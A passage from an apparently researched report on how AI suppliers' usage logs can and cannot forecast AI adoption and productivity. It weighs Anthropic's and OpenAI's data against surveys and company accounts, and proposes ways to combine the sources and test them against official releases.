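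Cohort data seem like the obvious way to separate the two, but they leave a gap that more data of the same kind can't fill. Suppose a supplier records these weekly messages per employee for two cohorts:

| Joined | July 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| July 2025 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

Three explanations fit every number in the table exactly. In the first, learning adds four messages every six months, new models add nothing, and later customers are keener, sending two more messages than earlier ones did at the same stage. In the second, learning and new models each add two, and the cohorts are alike. In the third, learning adds nothing, new models add four, and later customers are less keen.

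A firm's time as a customer is today's date minus the date it joined, so the three possible causes depend on only two independent dates. The supplier can therefore shift a steady trend from one cause to another without changing the fit. The three readings give the same forecast as long as everything continues as before, but different forecasts if something changes. If no better model appears in the second half of 2026, the first reading predicts four more messages per employee, the second two, and the third none.

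Sudden changes are easier to attribute than steady trends. Learning can't explain why use accelerated in all of OpenAI's enterprise cohorts at once in early 2026. New models are an obvious possible cause, but so are new product features and changes in what executives asked of their staff.

To look for learning among individual users, Anthropic compared Claude conversations from one week of February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow task, and 4 points after further adjustments for the model, the type of use and the country. Experienced users also brought harder work, as the schooling needed to understand their prompts rose by almost a year for each year they had used Claude.

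Everyone in that comparison had access to the models available in the same week, so better models over time can't explain the gap. But it could reflect differences in who signed up early or who stayed. Suppose 100 people join, half of whom succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%. If 40 of the less successful people give up, the average success rate among those who remain rises from 70% to about 77%, although nobody has learned anything. Anthropic doesn't observe people who left, and it says that separating learning from these effects will take more time. Claude also judged which conversations were successful, so part of the gap could reflect how experienced users write.

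A forecaster who assumes that new users will improve at the rate this snapshot implies will probably overestimate their progress. Later users are likely to include more casual ones, like the people who arrived after the Super Bowl advertisements, and they may never use Claude the way the early programmers did.

### Internet traffic and flu searches

The best-known forecast based on a supplier's usage figures was badly wrong. In the late 1990s, people in the telecoms industry claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The most prominent claims came from WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest internet networks. A US Department of Commerce report repeated the figure in 1998. Outsiders had little data to check it against, because the government's traffic statistics ended in 1995, when private companies took over from its backbone network.

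Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs collected what figures they could from individual networks for *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), and found that traffic was growing by about 100% a year. The industry claimed that it was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Over four years, traffic would grow about 25,000-fold at that rate, compared with 16-fold at the rate Coffman and Odlyzko found.

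Odlyzko found that internet traffic did double about every 100 days in 1995 and 1996, when the web was new to most people. But people treated that exceptional growth as constant and kept repeating the figure after it had stopped being true. Telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than the traffic needed, and the excess contributed to the industry's crash after 2000. Forecasts of data-centre demand rely on AI suppliers' growth rates in much the same way, and those rates also start from very low bases. A forecaster should ask for the latest quarter's growth as well as the rate since launch.

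Google Flu Trends failed for a different reason. From 2008, it used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took about two weeks to appear, so search data offered faster estimates, just as usage logs are faster than surveys. But Google's engineers had screened 50 million search terms against only 1,152 official data points, so some terms were bound to match the past figures by chance.

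In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and three colleagues reported that Google Flu Trends had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its estimate was more than double the CDC's. They suspected that changes to the search engine had contributed, since Google had begun suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms, which increased flu-related searches without any increase in flu. AI suppliers' logs have the same weakness whenever a new feature prompts people to send more messages.

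Flu Trends still improved forecasts when combined with CDC data. Lazer and colleagues found that its average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple forecast from the agency's two-week-old figures. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23.

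## Whether more usage means more output

Lazer and colleagues could check Google Flu Trends against the CDC's patient counts. Forecasters who want to estimate productivity from AI usage have no such count, because no statistical agency records the output that AI adds. They have to infer output from usage in steps, and some of the gain can be lost at each step.

An accounting firm's staff might start drafting client reports with a chatbot and save perhaps four hours in a 40-hour week. Output per worker rises only if they fill those hours with work that clients will pay for. If they polish the reports further or go home earlier, the firm bills the same amount as before. If they draft more reports, the partner who has to sign each one may be too busy to keep up. If the firm does sell more, some of its new clients may come from a rival, so its own output rises while the economy's barely changes.

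Suppose half of the staff use AI and each saves 10% of the week, which is 5% of the firm's hours. If half of that time goes into extra work, and a third of the extra work is held up waiting for the partner, the firm's output rises by about 1.7%. A supplier can see the usage in its logs and estimate the time saved in the chat, but the logs don't show how staff spend the saved hours, how much work is waiting for the partner, or what happens at the rival.

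### From conversations to national growth

In late 2025, Anthropic tried to use chat logs to estimate AI's effect on national productivity. It sampled 100,000 Claude.ai conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional alone and how long it took the user with Claude's help. By these estimates, the average task would have taken a person 1.4 hours and cost about $55 in wages, and Claude's help saved about 80% of the time. The estimated savings varied widely, from curriculum planning, which took users 11 minutes instead of the 4.5 hours a teacher would need, to checking diagnostic images, which became only 20% faster.

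Anthropic then matched the conversations to O*NET tasks, had Claude estimate how workers in each occupation divide their time between tasks, and added up the savings with a version of Hulten's theorem:

gain in labour productivity ≈ sum over all tasks of (occupation's share of wages) × (task's share of working time) × ln(time without AI / time with AI)

For example, Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. If AI cuts that time by 80%, they do this work five times as fast, and their productivity gain from this one task is 0.23 × ln 5, or 37%. If programmers earned 1% of all wages, this would add 0.37% to national productivity. Anthropic counted no gain from tasks that did not appear in its sample.

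The total gain in labour productivity was 1.8% a year for ten years, which would double the US growth rate since 2019. Software developers accounted for 19% of that gain. The equivalent gain in total factor productivity was about 1.1% a year.

The logarithm in the formula matters more than it seems to. An 80% saving on 11% of the country's paid work would produce a total of this size. Suppose a worker spends 4.4 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks that AI lets her finish in 80% less time. If she produces the same work, she finishes three and a half hours sooner, and her output per hour rises by 10%. Anthropic's formula gives 19% because it assumes that she still spends 4.4 hours on those tasks, that she gets five times as much of them done, and that her employer has a good use for the extra work.

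Anthropic relaxed this assumption in its January 2026 report, using a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records. It also adjusted for failures by multiplying each time saving by the success rate for that task. By Claude's own assessment, it succeeded in 66% to 70% of tasks on Claude.ai, depending on how much education the task required. In the API, success fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person under an hour to about 45% on those that would take five hours or more.

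| Assumption | Points added to annual labour productivity growth |
| --- | --- |
| Original method | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failures | 1.2 (Claude.ai), 1.0 (API) |
| Tasks are poor substitutes for each other | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Poor substitutes, allowing for failures | 0.8 (Claude.ai), 0.6 (API) |
| Tasks are good substitutes for each other | 2.2 to 2.6 |

A teacher's work fits the "poor substitutes" rows. AI can speed up lesson planning, but the teacher still has to teach the class, and extra lesson plans do not make up for missing classes. Claude's failures matter less when other tasks limit a job in this way, and allowing for them lowers the estimate by only about 0.1 points. Most jobs are probably more like the teacher's than like one where the worker can drop the slow tasks and do more of the fast ones, so the figures below 1.0 seem a better starting point than 1.8.

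### Testing the assumptions

The calculation rests on Claude's estimates of time. Anthropic checked them by rewording the instructions it gave Claude, and the answers barely changed, which shows only that the estimates are consistent. It also had Claude estimate how long 1,000 real software tasks had taken, using only their titles and descriptions. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for forecasts by the developers, who also knew the code.

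This is a good result, but Claude's estimates were too long for short tasks and too short for long ones. If Claude estimates 30 minutes for an email that would take a person ten, and the user finishes it with Claude in six, the estimated saving is 80% when the true saving is 40%. Both checks also covered only the time a person needs without Claude. The time people take with Claude is harder to know, because the logs end with the last message.

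Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot count the time people spend checking and correcting work after they close the chat. Multiplying by the success rate corrects for only part of this, because it treats a failed task as saving nothing when the user has lost the time spent trying. GDPval's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Experts in GDPval needed about 27% of a task's normal time to review the model's work. Anthropic's average task takes 84 minutes without AI and 17 with it. Adding 23 minutes of review, and 84 minutes to redo the task in the third of cases where Claude fails, brings the expected time to about 68 minutes, which reduces the saving from four fifths to one fifth.

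This example understates the saving in some ways, since people do part of their checking inside the chat and a failed attempt can still help. Better models would also raise the saving, to 37% at a success rate of 85%. But the effect on the national estimate is large. Even if everyone adopted AI, a 20% saving on the same 11% of work would add only about 0.25 percentage points to annual growth, and a 37% saving about 0.5 points.

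Workers' own reports suggest a similar range. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey of November 2024, workers who used generative AI said it had saved them 5.4% of their hours in the previous week, which amounts to 1.4% of all workers' hours. Since workers spent 4.1% of all hours using AI, each hour of use saved about 20 minutes, which cut the time their tasks took by 25%. If Anthropic's 80% were typical, an hour with Claude would replace five hours of work. Models improved between the two estimates, but probably not enough to explain such a large difference.

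People can also misjudge the time they save. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools in that trial are now old, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. The developers' mistaken belief is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time they saved. Other trials that Anthropic cites found savings of 14% to 56%.

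Anthropic assumed the ten-year horizon rather than deriving it from logs. It assumes that by the end of that period, workers everywhere will use AI for every task in its sample. In effect, it estimated the value of a fully adopted Claude of 2025 and divided it by ten. The four earlier technologies that Arnon studied had reached only 40% to 50% of workers after a decade. If AI does half of the eligible work by then, the revised estimate of 1.0 to 1.2 points falls to 0.5 to 0.6.

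Anthropic describes its figure as an exercise, not a prediction. The estimate is biased downward by some of its assumptions, which hold the models at their 2025 quality and leave out faster research and any reorganisation of firms. But people bring Claude the cases where they expect it to help, and Anthropic applies the savings from those cases to every instance of the task, which biases the estimate upward. The calculation is more useful for comparing one year with the next than for forecasting the level of productivity.

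### What firms report

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions about AI. 69% of the firms used it, but 89% of the executives reported no effect on labour productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years, and more than nine in ten reported no effect on employment. But a manager would hardly notice a small gain. If productivity had risen by 5% at all of the other 11% of firms, the average gain would still be only about 0.5% over three years, far less than sales vary for other reasons.

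The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, with 0.8% more output and 0.7% fewer workers, so about half of the gain would come from cutting jobs. American executives expect 2.25%, or about 0.75% a year. Executives' forecasts of AI's effect on productivity have no track record yet. Firms' six-month plans to adopt AI have been accurate in BTOS, but a firm decides for itself whether to adopt, while its productivity also depends on whether the tools work and whether customers buy more.

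British surveys seem to contradict these results because most firms using AI believe that their staff work faster, though few can point to higher sales. The Next Web reports that, across several surveys, at least three quarters of firms using AI cite productivity gains, but only about 12% report higher revenue. That 12% is close to the result of Yotzov and colleagues' survey, in which the 11% of executives who reported any effect represent at most 16% of the firms that used AI. Headlines often don't distinguish time savings from higher sales. For example, Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026) describes a British Chambers of Commerce survey in which firms reported that AI saved staff time.

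The rapid spread of AI makes these percentages harder to compare from year to year. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) draws on telephone interviews with a representative sample of 3,503 British firms between January and April 2026. The share using AI had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32% (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*), so half of the adopters were new.

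Suppose that 16 of every hundred firms adopt AI in the first year, and 12 of them report gains in both years. Another 16 adopt it in the second year, and 6 of those report gains. The share of adopters reporting gains falls from 75% to 56%, while the number of firms reporting them rises from 12 to 18. One would expect that share to fall when adoption doubles, and the decline doesn't show that AI has become less useful.

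### Linking AI use to company accounts

Researchers have also compared firms' use of AI with their financial accounts. For *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) took the paragraphs about AI from the annual reports of 510 large American companies for 2016 to 2025. They had GPT-5-mini grade each company from 1 (no sign of AI use) to 5 (AI embedded across the business). The share of companies graded 5 rose from 3.1% in 2022 to 11.4% in 2025. By then half of the technology companies were graded 5. Outside technology and finance, the share rose from 1.0% to 5.7%.

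Companies risk penalties for misleading statements in these reports, and the industry averages correlate well with BTOS (0.76) and Ramp's index (0.87). The grades for individual companies are less reliable. Netflix, known for its film recommendation software, has a 1 in all ten years. Amphenol, which makes electrical connectors, went from 1 in 2023 to 5 in 2025, probably because AI data centres buy its products.

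Yu and colleagues then compared each company with itself at different stages of adoption, controlling for changes that affected all companies in a given year. The table shows their estimates for companies outside the technology sector, relative to years when the company had a grade of 1, with standard errors in brackets.

| Stage of adoption | Revenue per employee | Profit margin (percentage points) |
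| --- | --- | --- |
| 2: exploring | −4.1% (1.4) | −1.7 (1.6) |
| 3: pilots | −4.3% (1.2) | −2.7 (1.3) |
| 4: in production | −1.2% (2.5) | +2.4 (2.8) |
| 5: deep integration | −0.1% (3.8) | +12.6 (4.2) |

Revenue per employee was about 4% lower while companies explored AI and ran pilots, and was back at its starting level among those that had integrated it deeply. But the data could not have detected a modest gain. The standard error is 3.8 percentage points, so the true effect of deep integration could be anywhere from a 7% fall to a 7% rise. Detecting the 1.4% gain that the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study expect would take about 30 times as many deeply integrated companies, far more than the index contains.

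The 12.6-point difference in profit margins is statistically significant, but only 19 companies outside technology had reached the last stage. Profitable companies may be the ones that can afford to integrate AI, and Yu and colleagues present all these results as correlations. Revenue per employee is a rough measure of productivity because it also rises when a company outsources work.

The most precise evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers can match surveys of workers to official records. In a 2025 study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this for 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots can help with. Users reported saving about 3% of their time on average. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the study found no effect on pay or recorded hours and could rule out effects larger than 1%. Output could still have risen without pay rising if firms kept the whole gain as profit.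 But saving 3% of users' hours would have only a small effect on the national accounts. The data end in 2024, so they don't cover the later spread of AI agents.

### The productivity J-curve

The J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021, is a hopeful way to interpret these results. Firms that adopt a technology like AI have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and connect systems. This work is an investment, but accountants mostly record it as ordinary wages, and it produces nothing the firm can sell. Measured productivity therefore falls while firms invest and rises when the investment pays off.

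Suppose two firms each have 100 workers and normally sell 100 units a year. In the first year, both take ten workers off their usual jobs to reorganise the business around AI. The other 90 produce 92 units with the new tools. In the second year, everyone returns to normal work. Firm A's reorganisation succeeds, but Firm B's does not, and B gains only a little from the tools.

| | Units sold | Workers | Measured output per worker |
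| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before, both firms | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Year 1, both firms | 92 | 100 | 0.92 |
| Year 2, Firm A | 108 | 100 | 1.08 |
| Year 2, Firm B | 102 | 100 | 1.02 |

Measured output per worker falls by 8% in the first year. If Firm A's reorganisation was worth the ten units that those workers would otherwise have made, its true output that year was 102, a rise of 2%. In the second year the official figures overstate Firm A's productivity gain, because the firm is using up an asset that does not appear in its accounts. If the reorganisation loses a fifth of its value each year, the firm uses up two units of that value, and total factor productivity is 108/102, or about 6% higher than before, instead of 8%.

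In the first year nobody can tell the two firms apart, because they sell the same amount and both would say they are investing for the future. The value of the reorganisation depends on what happens afterwards, so an initial fall, or no change, is consistent with either a later boom or no gain at all. The same problem applies to the whole economy in 2026. Flat revenue per employee among AI users could be the bottom of a J-curve, or the tools may not be doing much for sales.

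Other evidence supports the general pattern. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Kristina McElheran and her co-authors, in which productivity at American manufacturers that adopted AI fell at first and rose later. That study covered industrial AI from before ChatGPT, which took more work to install than a chatbot does. In Yu and colleagues' own estimates, revenue per employee dips and recovers but does not rise further.

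The hopeful reading requires firms to be making the hidden investment now, so forecasters can test it before any boom arrives. The consultancy BCG argues that most firms leave out the redesign and training that AI needs, though it sells that kind of help and so has an interest in the claim. If BCG is right, the J-curve is a poor explanation for today's flat figures, since firms that haven't reorganised have no delayed gains to come. A survey of how many staff hours firms have spent on retraining and redesign would be a better test than another year of token counts.

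### When usage becomes a target

Usage stops being just a by-product of work once managers reward it, because employees then use AI more in order to raise their usage. Economists call this general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them as targets.

Suppose a company's engineers use a million tokens for each finished feature, and the company then starts ranking them by token use. An engineer can have an agent write the same feature three times and keep one version, which triples tokens without increasing output. A forecaster who still assumes a million tokens per feature would report three times as many features. Weekly user counts can be inflated too. If a manager has to show that 90% of staff use the chatbot each week, people will log in and ask it something just to meet the target.

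Suppliers add to this pressure. Each month OpenAI ranks its customers by tokens per user, which gives executives who want to catch up a number to raise. Spending is somewhat harder to inflate, because the company has to pay for wasted tokens and will eventually ask why. But a minimum AI budget would distort spending figures too.

Agents that run for hours weaken the link between tokens and output, even when nobody is inflating their usage to impress a manager. An agent rereads files, tests its own work and starts again after a mistake, and every attempt adds tokens. Anthropic measured success rates of roughly 60% for short API tasks and 45% for long ones. If an agent retries each job until it succeeds, those rates mean an average of 1.7 attempts per finished short job and 2.2 per finished long job. Moving from short jobs to long ones would therefore raise tokens per hour of useful work by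 about a third through retries alone.

Better models have the opposite effect. If the success rate on long jobs doubled from 45% to 90%, the average number of attempts per finished job would fall from 2.2 to 1.1, and the same work would take half the tokens. Token use could then level off just as AI became much more useful. But firms would probably give AI more jobs if each took fewer tokens to finish, so total use could rise or fall.

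### Which log measures come closest

No log measure has yet tracked output reliably. None of Chatterji and colleagues' four measures of intensity was significantly related to revenue per employee. The most promising evidence comes from Bonney and colleagues' survey, in which managers of firms that used AI for more functions and tasks reported better performance. A supplier could therefore measure how many different parts of a customer's business use its product, if its logs can be matched to job titles or task labels.

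Based on the reasoning in this section, the most promising measure is completed work, meaning the hours a person would have needed for the tasks the AI completed successfully. Failed attempts don't raise this measure, and it doesn't fall when a better model needs fewer tokens. Anthropic already estimates both the hours and the success. But Claude judges its own success, and the measure covers only time saved, so it would count the accountants' reports as finished while they were still on the partner's desk.

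No published study has compared this measure with firms' output. Such a study would need several years of accounts, because the gains from AI may take as long to appear as those from computers did. In the meantime, American executives' expectation of about 0.75% a year is a better-supported productivity forecast than one derived from token growth.

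## How usage logs can be combined with other sources and tested

Forecasters can combine token counts with executives' expectations, using standard statistical methods for combining several imperfect measurements of one quantity. These methods suit AI adoption because the four kinds of evidence about it have different weaknesses. Forecasters can use surveys to estimate the current level of adoption, exposure scores and costs to set a range of ceilings, past technologies to estimate a plausible speed, and logs to track the latest changes in how heavily firms use AI.

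### One true path and several readings of it

The method assumes that on any date there is a true share of firms using AI, which nobody observes. Each source measures that share with random noise and perhaps a lasting bias. In *Improving the Accuracy of Economic Measurement with Multiple Data Sources*, Cajner, Crane and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to American employment. They assumed that true job growth follows an unobserved path, and treated the government's monthly survey of employers and their own index of ADP's payroll records as two noisy measures of it. Earlier researchers had mostly treated the official figure as the truth and tried to predict it.

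For AI adoption, the forecaster would repeat three steps:

1. Take the latest estimate of the share of firms using AI, with its standard error.
2. Project it forward along an S-curve to the date of the next reading.
3. When the reading arrives, move the projection part of the way towards it.

If P is the variance (squared standard error) of the projection and R that of the reading, the forecaster moves the estimate from the projection toward the reading by a fraction P / (P + R) of the gap between them. Suppose the projection is 26% and the new BTOS figure is 25%, each with a standard error of one point. The fraction is a half, so the new estimate is 25.5%, and its standard error falls to 0.7 points. If the reading had a standard error of two points, the fraction would be a fifth and the estimate 25.8%. This procedure is called the Kalman filter.

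The second step adds ceilings and speeds. The table starts from 25% of firms, roughly the latest BTOS rate, and uses a speed (k) of 0.5 a year, at which a technology takes about nine years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

| Ceiling | Share of firms in six months | Share of firms in five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 27.3% | 38% |
| 60% | 28.7% | 54% |
| 90% | 29.8% | 74% |

Projections that assume different ceilings differ by only 2.5 points after six months but by 36 points after five years. A forecaster should therefore keep the full range of ceilings and, over time, give more weight to those whose projections match the new readings. The same applies to the speed of adoption, which can be estimated only roughly from past technologies.

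A forecasting model that includes usage logs needs a second hidden variable that changes over time, for how much the average adopting firm uses AI. The logs measure this depth directly for one supplier's customers, but the supplier's count of new customers is only a weak indicator of breadth, meaning how many firms have adopted AI.

The model also needs a bias term for each source. Because these biases can drift, Cajner and colleagues reset their index each year to the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, so the ADP records determined only the movements within each year and since the last reset. For AI adoption, the nearest substitute for that census is the BTOS supplement, which the Census Bureau ran last winter, two years after the previous one. Between supplements, the forecaster would have to increase the model's uncertainty about each supplier's bias.

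### How much the logs would change a forecast

Suppose a forecast based on surveys, with a ceiling and speed from the other sources, is that adoption will rise by 4 points in six months, with a standard error of 2. A forecast based on logs is for a rise of 8 points, with a standard error of 4. If their errors are independent, the best combination weights each forecast by one over its variance. The weights are 1/4 and 1/16, or 80% and 20% of the total:

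combined forecast = 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8 points

standard error = 1 / √(1/4 + 1/16) = 1.8 points

Adding the logs raises the forecast by 0.8 points and reduces its standard error only modestly, by about a tenth. The reduction is smaller if the two forecasts' errors are correlated, which they probably are, since an unexpectedly good new model next month would make both forecasts too low.

| Correlation between the errors | Weight on the logs | Combined forecast | Standard error |
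| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 4.8 points | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 4.5 points | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 4.0 points | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the logs are worth nothing to this forecast, even though they contain real information about adoption.

An unnoticed bias has a similar effect. If the log-based forecast is on average 4.5 points too high, perhaps because the supplier is winning customers from a rival, a fifth of that bias carries over into the combined forecast. Its typical error is then about 2 points, the same as without the logs.

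Usage logs could be very useful for predicting how heavily firms use AI, which surveys measure poorly, even if the same logs are nearly useless for predicting how many firms use it. If a survey-based forecast of depth of use had a standard error of 4 and a log-based one had a standard error of 2, adding the logs would cut the error to 1.8.

These standard errors are invented, and real ones can come only from past forecasts. Cajner and colleagues found that the payroll index and the government survey deserved about equal weight, which they thought unsurprising because the two samples were similar in size. After allowing for employers that didn't respond, they put the survey's coverage at about 15% of private-sector workers, not far below ADP's share. An AI supplier can't assume that its logs deserve as much weight as BTOS.

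### The with-and-without test

The best test is to forecast BTOS releases that haven't come out yet. On the day of each release, the forecaster would use two models to predict the rates in the next release and the rates three and six months ahead, for the whole country, each industry and each size class. The first model would use past BTOS rates, firms' stated plans and an S-curve. The second would be the same model with the logs added. The forecaster would then compare the two models' average squared errors over many releases.

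The test must use the logs as they stood on the forecast date, because a supplier that changes its classifier may also revise its past figures. The test would be worth running twice, once with the supplier's logs up to that date and once with only the figures public by then, because forecasts from the logs might pass when forecasts from the public figures fail. The data in OpenAI's August 2026 paper ended in March, so an outsider who used it to forecast six months past the last data would have had about one month of warning.

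Forecasters should also publish their forecasts before each release. Otherwise a supplier with dozens of log measures could pick whichever happened to work, as Google's engineers did with search terms for flu. Preferably, an outsider would score the forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that institutions forecasting human-level AI be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

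In the example above, adding the logs lowers the average squared error from 4 to 3.2. Errors vary so much between forecasts that, if they are normally distributed, it takes about 70 independent forecasts for that gain to reach twice its standard error. BTOS has about 26 releases a year, but six-month forecasts made two weeks apart cover almost the same period, so each year contains only two that don't overlap. Testing on the national rate alone would therefore take more than 30 years. Twenty industries would supply 40 forecasts a year if they moved independently, but a new model tends to affect many industries at once.

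Shorter horizons allow more independent forecasts, but the adoption rate barely changes over them. The Census Bureau reported that AI adoption stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, so a forecast of no change was never off by more than about three points. Many of the differences between successive releases are noise, which usage logs can't predict.

Large firms offer a better chance of a clear result. Averaged over six surveys, the rate among firms with 250 or more employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October, according to Willison's tabulation. They are also the kind of firm that buys enterprise products. But Allen's figures imply that only about 2% of BTOS respondents are that large, or roughly 440 firms in each survey. With a sample that small, the standard error of a 40% rate is about 2.3 points before the Bureau's weighting, which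 tends to increase it. Averaging six surveys reduces the error to about one point.

Forecasters can't use regular BTOS releases to score forecasts of the depth of AI use. They could instead use the share of working hours that people spend using AI, from the Real-Time Population Survey, or the number of business functions that use it, from the BTOS supplement. Hours are becoming a weaker measure as agents spread, and the supplement is rarely run, so the forecasts that logs should improve most are also the hardest to score.

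### What researchers have published so far

No published study has yet forecast AI adoption or productivity with and without a supplier's usage logs and scored both forecasts against later official figures.

The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* summarises a study by Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels that compared the share of firms expecting to be using AI in six months with the share using it six months later. On average the expected share was within 2 percentage points of the actual share, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and more recently at about the expected rate.

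Forecasts based on the logs have to improve on that 2-point error. The error is an average over a period when adoption was mostly below 10%, so it was large relative to the adoption rate. Industries whose plans were least accurate are the obvious place to look for an improvement. Highfill and Samuels also compared firms' reasons for adopting AI, such as automating tasks, with economic results years later, and often found no clear link. Firms' plans seem to predict whether they will use AI better than they predict what they will get from it.

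Other researchers have compared private data with BTOS rates for the same period. Anthropic compared its August 2025 API records with BTOS rates of AI use, which were about ten times as high in the information industry as in hotels and restaurants. It found that its own customers' use was similarly concentrated in tasks typical of the information industry. Yu and colleagues compared their grades of company reports with average BTOS rates for 2023 and 2024. Industries' ranks in AI use change slowly, so a private measure can match those ranks well without helping to forecast the next change.

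An episode from July 2025 suggests that private data could help with nowcasting, or estimating the current adoption rate before reliable official figures arrive. Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* reported a rise that month, while the BTOS rate fell from 9.3% to 8.4%. By early August the BTOS rate was 9.7%, so the fall was probably noise. A Kalman filter combining both series would have partly discounted the fall, but so would a simple average of several surveys.

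A better opportunity came that autumn, when the government shutdown stopped BTOS for six weeks. Ramp's index continued, and *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* reported that adoption among Ramp's retail customers had risen two points in a month, to 36%. A forecaster could have used the index to fill the gap, but nobody could have checked the estimates for accuracy, because the Census Bureau broadened its question when the survey resumed.

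The payroll research suggests that usage logs could pass or fail the test. Cajner and colleagues cite studies finding that ADP's monthly report followed the official employment figures closely but didn't appear to improve forecasts that already used other information, such as economists' consensus. Their own index, built from ADP data, did help. A supplier's headline growth rate could likewise fail the test while a carefully weighted series from the same logs passes.

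### Who can get the data

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could run the test on their own logs now, but outsiders mostly can't because they would need weekly customer counts and usage, broken down by industry and customer size. Chatterji and colleagues published only a growth index and results for a random sample of public companies, and Anthropic releases snapshots of what people ask Claude to do.

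In June 2026, OpenAI invited proposals from outside researchers, offering each chosen project $25,000, a further $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers control their study design and analysis but must coordinate publication through OpenAI's review. OpenAI won't share conversations under any circumstances, but the test needs only counts. None of the ten suggested research questions concerns forecasting adoption, although the list isn't exhaustive. If the researchers found that the logs add nothing, that result would have to go through review by OpenAI, which sells the product.

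Pooling several suppliers' logs would remove much of the error that comes from customers switching between them. Competing suppliers have little reason to share their customer lists with one another, but customers can see all their own accounts. Ramp's tool for tracking token bills imports usage from each AI provider that a business connects, and records the provider and model. A firm that moves work from OpenAI to Anthropic stays in the data if it has connected both. The data cover only businesses that use the tool, and Ramp says they aren't representative even of its own customers' AI spending.

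The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill that Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced in the U.S. Senate in April, would have the Labor Department pool usage data. AI suppliers and their business customers could voluntarily send the department aggregated data, which it would publish in a database. Senator Warner's office (2026) quotes an endorsement from the Business Software Alliance, an industry group.

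The bill would be some help to forecasters. A supplier's first submission would include two years of history, enough to begin a backtest. But the data would have to be at least 91 days old, so a six-month forecast from the latest data would reach at most about three months into the future. The bill lists breakdowns by task, place and age group, but not by industry or firm size. It also doesn't list total volume, and shares of use by task can't show whether total use is rising. The department couldn't attribute any published data to a particular supplier, so if a large one joined midway, outsiders might mistake its arrival for a change in how people use AI.

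Official business records would solve more of these problems. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2026), where Goldschlag works, proposes more data-sharing agreements between AI companies and statistical agencies. If suppliers sent the Census Bureau their customers' names and weekly usage, the Bureau could match them to its register of businesses. It could then count each firm once, even if the firm buys from several suppliers, and also count firms that buy from none. EIG also wants the Bureau to link BTOS answers to its records of employers and employees, which would show how hiring changes at firms that use AI. At a Senate hearing in July, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center likewise urged lawmakers to link business surveys to data on hiring and wages (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*, 2026).

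Matching usage logs to company accounts has already proved slow. Chatterji and colleagues found usage data for 534 American public companies but had to drop 117 because their usage data and available accounts didn't overlap. Of those, 67 had started using ChatGPT Enterprise after their latest available accounts. Census records cover private firms too, but they would also lag behind the logs.

Payroll companies are a precedent for sending private records to the government. According to ADP Research's *Bias in data*, the official employment census has historically received about 40% of its data from payroll providers, which file on their clients' behalf. Employers have to report that information anyway, but no federal law requires them to report AI use. Many enterprise contracts restrict what a supplier may disclose, and the Senate bill would leave those restrictions in place, so the data could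 omit many of the largest users.

New York's legislature has passed a bill that would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce and business practices. In late August 2026 its supporters were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). If the state enforced the reporting widely, forecasters could have data closer to a census for correcting the bias in usage logs, though only for one state.

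Brookings' *Counting AI* comes closest to proposing this combination. It recommends using both surveys and suppliers' logs to build an index of how intensively each industry and region uses generative AI. It also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead work on common standards for usage figures, which would help because suppliers now count tasks differently. But an index that blends the sources with fixed weights would not show whether the logs should have any weight.

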